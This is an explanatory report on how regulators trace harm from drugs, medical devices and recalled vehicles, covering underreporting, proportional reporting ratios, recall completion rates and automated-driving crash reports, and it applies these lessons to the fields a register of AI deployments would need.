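Bill Inman, who ran the Yellow Card scheme in its early years, listed reasons why doctors don't report adverse drug reactions, and researchers still use his list. It includes complacency (believing that regulators allow only safe drugs on the market), fear of lawsuits, embarrassment about reporting a mere suspicion, ignorance of what to report, and lethargy. A 2009 review found that professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to underreporting, according to its 2023 update, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues).

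*Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to file a report. Training and a simpler form could help them.

People who do not realise that they have seen a reaction are harder to help. In a survey of 132 Finnish healthcare professionals, 38% said they had not always reported suspected reactions, according to *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*. Fifty-five had never filed a report, and 78% of those said they would have done so if they had suspected a reaction. Some may have been lucky or have worked in jobs where reactions are rare, but others had probably seen reactions and blamed the patient's illness. AI makes this problem worse, because a nurse who does not know that software produced a patient's risk score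 has no reason to suspect the software.

Health professionals also often see harm from medical devices without reporting it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The figures come from partly different surveys with widely varying results, so they do not give an exact reporting rate.

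A legal duty to report does not by itself prevent underreporting. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. When GAO reviewed the system in the 1990s, it found that the FDA had received far fewer reports from hospitals and similar facilities than it expected, and that many were incomplete. GAO partly blamed the FDA, which had been slow to issue its final rules and had not regularly explained them to the facilities. The FDA also struggled to handle the reports it did receive, and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years while it gave priority to deaths and serious injuries.

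### Finding a pattern in incomplete reports

Regulators can still learn a good deal from a database with most of the events missing. They often look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. The standard measure is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which comes from a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose the database contains these reports about the painkiller and all other drugs:

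| | Liver injury | All other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

The formula divides liver injury's share of the painkiller's reports by its share of the reports for all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (500/50,000) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

Liver injury is ten times as common among the painkiller's reports as among the rest. By one widely used rule of thumb, a pattern deserves a closer look if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it. Specialists would then check the 20 reports for other causes, such as heavy drinking or a second drug.

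Some kinds of underreporting don't change the ratio. If doctors reported only half as many cases of each reaction to the painkiller, a would fall to 10 and b to 90. Liver injury would still make up 10% of the painkiller's reports, and the PRR would still be 10.

Uneven reporting does distort the PRR. Suppose a newspaper links the painkiller to liver damage, and doctors become four times as likely to report that reaction. The number of liver reports rises from 20 to 80 and the PRR from 10 to about 31, though the drug is no more dangerous. The opposite can happen if the painkiller also causes a harmless rash that brings in another 1,800 reports. Liver injury then falls from 20 of 200 reports to 20 of 2,000, or 1%, and the PRR drops to 1, so the warning disappears even though just as many people have damaged livers.

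A PRR of 10 also does not mean that the painkiller makes liver injury ten times as likely, because none of the four numbers in the table is a count of people who took the drug. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 reports came from among 2,000 patients or 2 million.

An AI regulator could use this method before it knew how widely any system was used. It could check, for example, whether missed emergencies make up a larger share of reports about one hospital triage tool than of reports about others. The reports would have to name products consistently and use the same categories of harm.

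### The missing denominator

Drug reports, like news-based records of AI incidents, lack a denominator. The FDA warns that nobody can use the reports in AEMS to estimate how often an event occurs. The database contains many duplicate reports, and a report does not establish that the drug caused the event.

Suppose a regulator has 100 incident reports about AI product A, which has 1,000 deployments, and 40 about product B, which has 100 deployments. Product A has more reports, but product B's reporting rate is four times as high, at 40 reports per 100 deployments compared with 10 for product A.

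Even that comparison is fair only if the two products' deployers are equally likely to report an incident. Suppose B's customers are mostly large hospitals with safety departments, which report half their incidents, while A's are small clinics that report one in twenty.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 40 |
| Deployments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reports per 100 deployments | 10 | 40 |
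| Share of incidents reported | 5% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 80 |
| Actual incidents per 100 deployments | 200 | 80 |

Product A turns out to be two and a half times as bad as B. The order reverses whenever B's deployers are more than four times as likely to report as A's. A gap of that size is realistic, since the middle half of the studies in Hazell and Shakir's review had reporting rates from 2% to 18%, a ninefold difference.

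The number of deployments is also a crude measure of use. One hospital might run its triage tool on 100,000 patients a year and another on 500. If the 100 deployments of product B handled far more patients than the 1,000 deployments of product A, B could have the lower rate per patient even with no difference in reporting. A register that counted only deployments would correct the first mistake, but the regulator would need to know how many patients each product handled to correct this one.

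Drug companies at least know how much they sell. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), who work for a drug company, used sales to measure underreporting for two kinds of eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared the number of spontaneous reports per 10,000 standard daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients. An AI provider that hosts its own software could make a similar calculation from its usage logs, provided someone had followed a sample of cases closely enough to find the unreported failures.

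### Denominators from health records

The 2007 law that required American sponsors to post trial results also required the FDA to build a system for actively looking for harm. That system, Sentinel, went into full operation in 2016. Health insurers and hospital groups keep their patients' records on their own computers but convert them to a common format, so the FDA can send them all the same query and get back totals instead of patients' files.

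Suppose the records show that 100,000 people started the new painkiller and 50 of them went to hospital with liver injury within six months. Over the same period, 200,000 people started an older painkiller and 40 of them went to hospital with liver injury. The rates are 50 and 20 per 100,000, so liver injury was two and a half times as common with the new drug. No doctor had to suspect either drug or fill in a form, because the pharmacy recorded the prescription and the hospital recorded the injury.

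Dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010, was an early test for Sentinel's pilot version. The FDA soon received a large number of reports of serious bleeding in patients taking it. Doctors had prescribed the older drug warfarin for decades and knew that it caused bleeding, so they had less reason to report new cases. In 2012 the FDA announced that, according to insurance and hospital records, new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. But a larger FDA study in 2014 found that, in patients aged 65 and over, dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin and more in the stomach and gut. The reports had given the FDA a useful reason to investigate, but they did not reliably show which drug was safer.

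Health records also miss some harm, because not all of it leads to medical care. Analysts who use them have to adjust for differences between patients, since people who receive a new drug may be sicker than those who receive an old one. Devices are harder to study than drugs because an insurance claim for a hip replacement usually does not name the model of the hip. Unique device identifiers could supply that information. An insurer's record of a chest scan is even less likely to show whether AI software helped to read the scan. Hospitals would have to record which patients each AI system was used on before anyone could build a version of Sentinel for AI.

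### Late and bundled device reports

A device manufacturer must normally report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to the FDA within 30 days of learning about it. The limit is five working days if the company must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*), so the database depends heavily on them reporting on time.

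*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compares the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report, using about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

| When the report arrived | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
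| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 adverse event reports on medical devices were definitely late, including 1,004 that concerned deaths. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts more than 1.2 million late reports, but more than half of those have no valid date and may have been on time. Among reports with valid dates, 16% were late. The share was highest for high-risk devices, at 22.4%, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

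Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could greatly reduce late reporting by dealing with a few companies. It would first have to find out why the reports were late. Becton Dickinson, a large device company, said its late reports came from a retrospective review of service records, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). A company that searches its old files and finds unreported events will look worse in these figures than one that never searches, so heavy fines for lateness could discourage such searches.

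The FDA itself has allowed some companies to keep events out of public view. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, they could send quarterly spreadsheets instead of a report on each event. Companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. It also found that more than a million older reports were in a database that only the FDA could see.

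The FDA said it ended the programme in 2019. However, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in The BMJ which found that the agency kept allowing summary reports under exemptions it never published. Some of these reports covered several events but listed only one, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. In 38% of the summary reports, the manufacturer selected "insufficient information" as the device problem. AI providers would also have good reason to ask for summary reporting, since one faulty update can cause thousands of near-identical errors. A summary could be useful to a regulator if it gave the correct number of events and listed the deployments where they happened.

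### Reports about AI-enabled devices

Only 215 of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019 concerned software sold as a medical device in its own right, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. That count excludes software inside a larger machine, such as a scanner.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared to reports from 2010 to 2023. It found only 943 reports, an average of just over one per device in up to 14 years. Manufacturers classified 91% of the events as malfunctions.

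A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275) together accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table contradicts the 98%. The four most-reported product categories made up 82% of the reports, and four devices cannot account for more than that. The reports are clearly concentrated in a few products, but the comparison with devices without AI is unreliable.

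Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these two products are worse than the rest. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and the glucose monitor goes directly to consumers, some of whom reported their own mistakes, including one who had used an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

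Recalls also suggest that adverse event reports miss many defects. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of adverse events, while 5.8% had been recalled. At least a few devices therefore had a defect serious enough for a recall but no adverse event report in the researchers' data.

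Many of the reports about AI devices lacked information that an investigator would need.

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The categories on the form also fit AI badly. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report gave any sign that the monitor was responsible. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company blamed a human analyst, but the database lists the event as an injury involving the device. Someone who counted only the category labels would misread all three events.

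Some faults in a predictive device appear only when someone compares many predictions with what happened to the patients, so no individual doctor would have grounds to file a report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may have been good, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its predictions are badly wrong.

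The form also has no way to report that a tool gives different answers for two patients who are medically alike, or that its accuracy has declined because its patients have changed. A tool developed in New York, for example, may perform worse in California, where different chronic conditions are common. Doctors who find a tool useless may just ignore it, and they have no duty to tell anyone.

More specific categories would solve part of the problem. From May to September 2026, reporters across all types of device used a code 14,605 times to indicate that no appropriate term was available, according to openFDA, the FDA's public data service. The international coding system that *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used to sort reports has 27 broad categories of device problem, and only one covers software, including AI.

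Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also file an update every three months if they have significantly changed a device's training data or the conditions of its use have changed. Unlike an incident report, an update would not depend on a doctor noticing harm. The manufacturer would still need to know where its product was being used and on what kind of patients, but it may not know when a hospital starts using it in a different ward.

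Software updates make the missing dates and locations more serious. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version. If a report gives neither the date nor the hospital, an investigator cannot tell which version was running, even with a complete list of where each version was installed.

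## How are recalled vehicles found, and how many are repaired?

A car maker that discovers a faulty part can usually work out which cars have it and who owns them now, even if the cars have been resold several times. Every modern vehicle has a *vehicle identification number* (VIN), a permanent 17-character code, and American states record the owner of each vehicle on their roads. A hospital's copy of an AI triage tool usually has neither a permanent number nor an official record of its current user.

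Even with both, many dangerous vehicles stay on the road. A recall's *completion rate* is the share of recalled items that the manufacturer has repaired, replaced or withdrawn. American vehicle recalls that began in 2024 had an average completion rate of 73.4%.

### A recall step by step

Suppose a manufacturer finds that one of its factories fitted brake hoses that can crack. It must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and explain which vehicles have it, why it is dangerous and how the company will fix it for free. The report must also give the part's name and any part number, which helps if other manufacturers bought the same hoses. NHTSA can also decide for itself that a defect exists.

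The manufacturer uses its production records to list the VINs of the affected cars, and then needs the owners' names and addresses. Most manufacturers buy these from data companies that collect registration records from the states, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). A privacy law restricts the use of these records but makes an exception for safety recalls.

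The manufacturer must mail a letter to every owner within 60 days of filing its report. If the parts are not ready, it sends an interim warning and writes again when they are. Owners can also look up their VIN on NHTSA's website, but only 18% of people in a 2019 survey had used the site to check for recalls.

Manufacturers then report their progress every quarter for two years and once a year for another three. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula:

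Completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Vehicles that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair count as remedied.

A recall's completion rate depends on which vehicles are deducted from the total as unavailable. In 2025 Toyota recalled 1,716 vehicles because the driver's airbag might not inflate. By July 2026 it had remedied 1,389, six had been scrapped, stolen or exported, and letters to the owners of another 135 could not be delivered, according to NHTSA's quarterly figures. The completion rate is 81% if only the six are deducted, and 88% if the 135 are deducted too. A manufacturer could therefore raise its rate by failing to find owners. NHTSA cannot independently check either the repairs or the deductions. A completion rate for a faulty AI system would have the same weakness if deployers that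 nobody could find were excluded from the total.

### Registration compared with a sales list

Federal law also requires manufacturers to record the name and address of the first purchaser of every vehicle (OpenJurist). If someone bought one of the cars with bad brake hoses in 2015 and sold it in 2019, the record would list only the 2015 buyer, who no longer owned it.

The state's record is more likely to be right, because the new owner must register the car to drive it legally and keep renewing the registration. The recall rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* therefore require manufacturers to write to the registered owner, and to the most recent purchaser they know of only if they cannot notify a registered owner. For replacement equipment, manufacturers have only the most recent purchaser they know of to contact.

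Recalls of other products have much lower completion rates. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives averages between 12% and 57% for tyres, child seats and other equipment recalled in 2024. None of these categories reached 40% in the previous three years. NHTSA attributes vehicles' higher rates mainly to state registration. Discarded items may also explain part of the gap, since tyres wear out and children outgrow their seats, and some owners may have thrown the recalled item away without telling anyone. But tyre makers must also record their first purchasers, so a compulsory sales list has not been enough to close the gap.

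Registration also misses what owners add to their cars. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Owners install openpilot themselves in other companies' cars, so a car's VIN does not show whether it has the software. In a recall, comma.ai could write to people who had bought its devices, but openpilot is open source, so the company may have no record of someone who installed a modified copy. A developer that publishes an open AI model has the same problem.

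### How many vehicles get repaired

The average completion rate for vehicle recalls ranged from 61.5% to 73.4% between 2014 and 2024. The 2024 rate was the highest, but it may not last, because the rate also reached 73% in 2018 and then fell. NHTSA normally measures each recall after five quarters of reports, so it has no average for 2025 yet.

An average completion rate can treat every recall equally or give more weight to larger ones. Fiat Chrysler repaired all of the about 700 vehicles in one recall and 86% of the about 3,000 in another. The simple average of the two rates is 93%, but only 89% of the vehicles were repaired. The average rate for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022, weighted by recall size, was 65.8%.

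The vehicle's age and the wait for a repair make a large difference.

| Group of recalls | Share of vehicles remedied |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Oldest vehicle 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Oldest vehicle 10 years old or more | 34% |
| Repair available within 60 days | About 80% |
| Repair available only after a year | About 50% |

The figures by age cover recalls from 2018 to 2022, and those by waiting time go back to 2010. NHTSA's table has the rates for the two older age groups reversed, which must be a mistake because its breakdown by model year shows lower repair rates for older vehicles.

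The age groups are also rough. Manufacturers report one total for each recall, so NHTSA has to classify the whole recall by its oldest vehicle, even if nearly all the others are new. NHTSA also cannot tell which models have lower repair rates. Similarly, a regulator that received only a total for a faulty AI product could not tell whether hospitals or small clinics were still running it.

New cars go back to the manufacturer's dealers for servicing under warranty, and the dealers know who the owners are. Older cars go to independent garages and change hands more often. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year.

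State records are better than a sales list but still contain many errors. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its notices. In another trial, people going door to door found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong, mostly because the owner had moved or sold the car. Some states collect phone numbers and email addresses, while others provide a single postal address. When two sources list different addresses, a data company's software may pick the older one.

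When parts are late, an owner who answers the first letter and is told to wait may not come back. Of the vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025, 79% had a repair ready within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Large recalls tend to have longer delays, probably because the manufacturer needs so many parts. Some of the apparent effect of waiting on repair rates may be due to the age of the vehicles, since some of the longest delays involved old cars.

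NHTSA has no power to make ordinary owners bring in their cars, and dealers may generally sell a used car with an outstanding recall. Some owners do not know about the recall, and GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) found that awareness affects repair rates. In December 2015, Congress told NHTSA to write a rule within 270 days requiring electronic recall notices as well as letters. In April 2026 the rule was still a proposal.

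Maryland found an inexpensive way to tell more owners about recalls. In 2018 it began checking VINs against a recall database before sending registration renewals, so that it could include a warning (Automotive Fleet, 2018). Owners could still renew without getting the repair.

### Takata's airbags

The largest recall in American history involved airbag inflators that many vehicle manufacturers had bought from one supplier, the Japanese company Takata. Inflators fill an airbag with gas in a crash, but some of Takata's could explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Nineteen manufacturers had to take part in the repairs. Many software companies would be in a similar position if they had all built products on the same faulty AI model.

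The number of recalled inflators kept growing while repairs were being made. In September 2017, 43 million had been recalled and 25 million of those still needed replacing, according to Insurance Journal (2017). By January 2020 the total had reached about 56 million, with 36 million repaired and 15.9 million unrepaired (Axios, 2020). Manufacturers had repaired roughly 18 million inflators in a little over two years, but the number outstanding had fallen by only 9 million. About 4 million inflators in the 2020 total were counted as neither repaired nor unrepaired, probably because their cars had been scrapped, exported or lost.

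The inflators had killed at least 16 people in the United States by the end of 2019 and had allegedly injured at least 250, according to NHTSA. The independent monitor overseeing the recalls later reported, in a document published by NHTSA, that about 50 million inflators had been "repaired or otherwise accounted for". That total is not comparable with the 36 million repairs because it includes inflators that were never replaced, such as those in scrapped cars.

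The unrepaired vehicles are mostly old, with an average model year of 2007. Manufacturers have classified up to 30% of some groups as unreachable. Mercedes-Benz completed only 12.2% of its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% of its other recalls from 2010 to 2022. Those figures come from the fifth quarter of each recall, when replacement parts were often still scarce, so its final Takata rate is probably higher.

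Manufacturers can find old cars, however. Some 2006 Ford Ranger trucks were so dangerous that owners were told not to drive them. According to NHTSA, the repair rate for these trucks rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October, and the rate for a group of high-risk 2001 to 2003 Hondas reached 96%. Across the Takata recalls, manufacturers tried repeated messages, free towing, mobile repairs and home visits. These methods are expensive, and manufacturers rarely do this much in an ordinary recall.

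### Repair by software update

Manufacturers can fix some defects without a dealer visit by sending new software to the car wirelessly. In early 2025 Tesla recalled 376,241 cars that could lose their power steering assistance, and fixed them with a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) lists 375,483 of them, or 99.8%, as remedied in the first quarterly report. By comparison, Toyota's first report on its airbag recall listed 38% of the vehicles as remedied.

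Tesla's cars were fairly new and already connected to the company, so the comparison overstates what an update could do for older vehicles. Even so, 528 of the Teslas remained unrepaired a year later. A car that is switched off in a garage or has a broken modem cannot receive an update, and some recalls need new parts as well as new software.

Manufacturers recalled about 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025 for defects that they could fix at least partly with software updates. These were 23% and 15% of all vehicles recalled in those years.

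When a recall repair is a remote software update, the manufacturer needs a working connection to the car more than it needs the owner's address. Updates also make the VIN less informative, because two cars that left the factory with the same software may be running different versions a month later. An investigator would need the car's update history to know which version the car was running when it crashed.

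A provider that hosts its own AI system could fix it just as quickly, without asking each deployer to do anything. But updating a hiring tool would not help the applicants the tool had already rejected. To find them, the provider would still need to know which employers had used the faulty version and when.

### Claims that Honda did not report

These repairs all depend on someone discovering the defect. In the 1990s, the treads of some Firestone tyres began to peel off at high speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Investigators eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 American deaths. Ford had started replacing the tyres in other countries before Firestone recalled them in the United States in August 2000.

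Congress responded that autumn with the TREAD Act, which introduced *early-warning reporting*. Manufacturers must regularly tell NHTSA about claims that their products killed or injured someone, and give it totals for complaints, warranty claims and reports from their own staff and dealers. They must also report safety recalls in other countries. NHTSA can therefore look for patterns across claims that individual customers and their lawyers would see only one at a time.

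The system works only if companies file the reports. Honda admitted in November 2014 that it had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over about eleven years. It blamed data-entry errors, a computer coding mistake and an overly narrow reading of the rules.

In January 2015 NHTSA announced two penalties against Honda of $35 million each, the legal maximum at the time. One was for failing to report the missing death and injury claims, and the other was for failing to report certain warranty and other repair claims. The first came to about $20,000 per missing claim, which is small for a company of Honda's size, but the FDA had never fined anyone for missing trial results.

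Honda's explanation, if accurate, also suggests that fines would not prevent every gap. A company that intends to comply can still lose reports for years if its software puts them in the wrong category. To notice such a mistake, an AI provider would need to compare its reports regularly with the complaints and legal claims it has received.

Early-warning reports also contain little information about dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a case on a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The agency's form listed one complaint and three videos from social media, but no early-warning reports of death or injury. The absence of such reports is what one would expect if the fleet of about 1,000 cars had been speeding but had not hit a child.

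### Crashes involving automated driving

NHTSA created a separate reporting requirement in 2021 for two kinds of driving technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the software in a driverless taxi, is meant to do all the driving under certain conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance* controls steering and speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the manufacturers, developers and operators it names to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. For both technologies, they must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report a crash if a vehicle needs towing or the property damage exceeds a set threshold.

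NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report many crashes within one or five days. They now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report the others monthly. NHTSA also added the minimum for property damage and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report.

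The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule to replace it, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. Reporting continued after April, and NHTSA has published data up to 15 May 2026. In a 2026 paperwork notice, NHTSA still treats the 2025 version of the order as current.

The public data are better for tracing than most AI incident reports because they include the make, model and model year, along with codes that link reports on the same crash or crashes involving the same vehicle. NHTSA removes the last six characters of the VIN to protect privacy. A company may also ask it to withhold the description of the crash, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the version of the driving system, so an outsider may not know which software was driving the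 car.

The number of reports also depends on how much data a car sends back. Suppose two manufacturers' Level 2 systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes. The first company's cars automatically transmit data after a crash, so the company learns of 95. The second company has to wait for customers or their lawyers to get in touch, and learns of 20. The first company would appear to have almost five times as many crashes.

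NHTSA warns about this bias. The same bias could make an AI provider that logs every customer's use look worse than a competitor that logs nothing. The crash reports also don't include the figures needed to calculate crash rates, because companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

Automatic data collection can also fail. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

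In October, NHTSA sent Tesla a follow-up letter listing more than 100 reports that might be late. The agency asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash, and whether system outages or faulty communication equipment in the cars had delayed the data. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

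NHTSA could identify these late reports by comparing each crash date with the report date, but that method cannot find a crash that a company never reported. In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a newspaper article as its source for the crash.

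## What must a deployment record contain?

A car recall works because each car has a permanent number and the state has an address for its owner. An AI deployment needs a fuller record because its software can change several times while its name and user stay the same. One way to identify the necessary fields is to work through each kind of tracing from start to finish and see where it would fail without a particular piece of information.

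### Twelve fields

| Field | What to enter | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment identifier | A permanent number that nobody reuses | Backward: an investigator cannot tell whether two complaints concern the same deployment |
| Deployer and contact | Legal name, and an address that someone checks | Backward: a complainant who knows only the organisation cannot find the record. Forward: nobody receives the warning |
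| Provider and any reseller | Each company between the developer and the deployer | Backward: the investigator cannot reach the people who can explain the fault. Forward: the provider loses track of its product after the first sale |
| System and version | Product name, and each version with its dates | Backward: the trace ends at a product name. Forward: the provider must warn every customer or guess |
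| Underlying model | Name, version and developer of any outside model | Forward: a model's developer cannot find the products that contain it |
| Purpose | The task or decision the deployer uses it for | Backward: the investigator cannot choose between one employer's two deployments |
| People affected | Groups such as patients or job applicants | Forward: the warning reaches the deployer, but nobody looks for the people harmed |
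| Place | Site, department or ward | Forward: a hospital group has to search all its hospitals |
| Start and end dates | First and last day of use | Backward: the investigator cannot tell whether the system was in use on the day |
| Status | Pilot, in use, suspended or retired | Forward: warnings go to unused copies, and nobody can work out what share of the active ones are fixed |
| Scale of use | Cases or decisions per month | Both traces still work, but regulators cannot calculate incident rates or warn the busiest sites first |
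| Link to logs | Who holds the logs, for how long, and how to request them | Backward: nobody can prove that the system handled a particular case |

The version field has to list past versions as well as the current one, because both backward and forward tracing need them. In forward tracing, a warning may have to go to deployers that ran a faulty version last year and have since replaced it.

The purpose field should describe what the deployer actually does with the system. Sidhu and colleagues separate intended use from actual use in their incident template, and the two can differ widely. For example, an employer that uses a hiring tool to decide redundancies puts its own staff at risk.

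Some deployers will be unable to complete every field, especially the one for the underlying model. Sidhu and colleagues want people who report incidents to mark certain details as known, estimated or unknown, and deployers could do the same. A blank model field might mean that the product contains no outside model or that nobody asked. An entry of "unknown" would at least prompt the register's staff to ask the provider.

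### The two-part code on medical devices

In 2013 the FDA ordered manufacturers to put a *unique device identifier* (UDI) on the labels and packaging of medical devices. Its *device identifier* gives the manufacturer and model, and its *production identifier* gives details such as the lot number, serial number and expiry date. If one batch of a pacemaker has bad batteries, a hospital can use the device identifier to find every patient with that model and the production identifier to pick out those whose pacemaker came from the bad batch.

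The label is useful in a recall only if someone copies the code into the patient's record. Dhruva, Ridgeway and colleagues, in *Exploring unique device identifier implementation and use for real-world evidence*, studied eight American health systems in 2021. Three had started recording the codes of implants, one was in the process of starting, and four had done so in a very limited way or not at all. All eight used the same brand of patient-record software. To be certified, such software must have a field for an implant's code, but no rule at the time required hospitals to fill it in.

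Even the three that recorded the codes recorded them only in some departments. One interviewee described three recalls in which staff had to search hundreds of patient records by hand. Another said there was no business case for recording the codes, because the hospital wanted projects that brought in revenue.

These eight systems belonged to a research network that studies devices using patient records, so they probably had more reason than most to record the codes. Nobody seems to have published a national figure for the share of implants with a code in the patient's record, but other accounts suggest it is low. An assessment by the barcode organisation GS1 US found that most manufacturers now label their devices but hospitals do not scan the codes consistently, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Top 10 Articles of 2025, #4*. The Hospitalist reports that information about implants "rarely"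 reaches electronic records.

South Korean data show that researchers may be unable to identify a product when they have only its general category. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* cites a study of 42,171 codes used in insurance claims. Only 32.62% had any registered device identifiers, with an average of 53 identifiers per code, so a claim might narrow the search only to dozens of products. *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* could identify patients who had received a dialysis catheter, but not which product or lot. Korea requires hospitals to document the identifiers of implants, but nobody had routinely transferred them to the type of database the study used.

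Governments have begun to put more pressure on hospitals to record implant codes. *The European Medical Device Regulation* explains that EU health institutions must have systems for recording the codes of certain high-risk implants. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, proposed in April 2026 that hospitals declare whether they record the complete code for each implant. FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System* describes the answer as "Yes" or "No", so it would not show what share of codes a hospital had missed. The final rule introduces the measure in 2027, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026).

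Recording the use of an AI system can be easier than recording an implant, because nobody needs to scan a label. A triage tool could automatically write its deployment identifier and version beside every score it adds to a patient's record. These entries would also let researchers link patients to AI systems, which they can't do with insurance claims.

### Component lists

Software companies use a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. If someone finds a security flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which products contain that component. The two leading formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP. Companies often choose SPDX for checking licences and CycloneDX for managing security flaws.

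SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of 92 volunteers chose 36 fields from 103 candidates. The AI section includes a model's version, licence, training and known risks. Only five of its 20 fields are compulsory, because the group cared more about getting developers to use the format than about completeness.

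*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares the two formats field by field. Both have places for a model's name, identifier and version. In this comparison, only CycloneDX had a clear counterpart to a list of file *hashes*. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost always changes if the file changes even slightly. Neither format had a field for *quantization*, storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers. Quantization can change a model's answers, so two offices could list the same model and version and still get different results.

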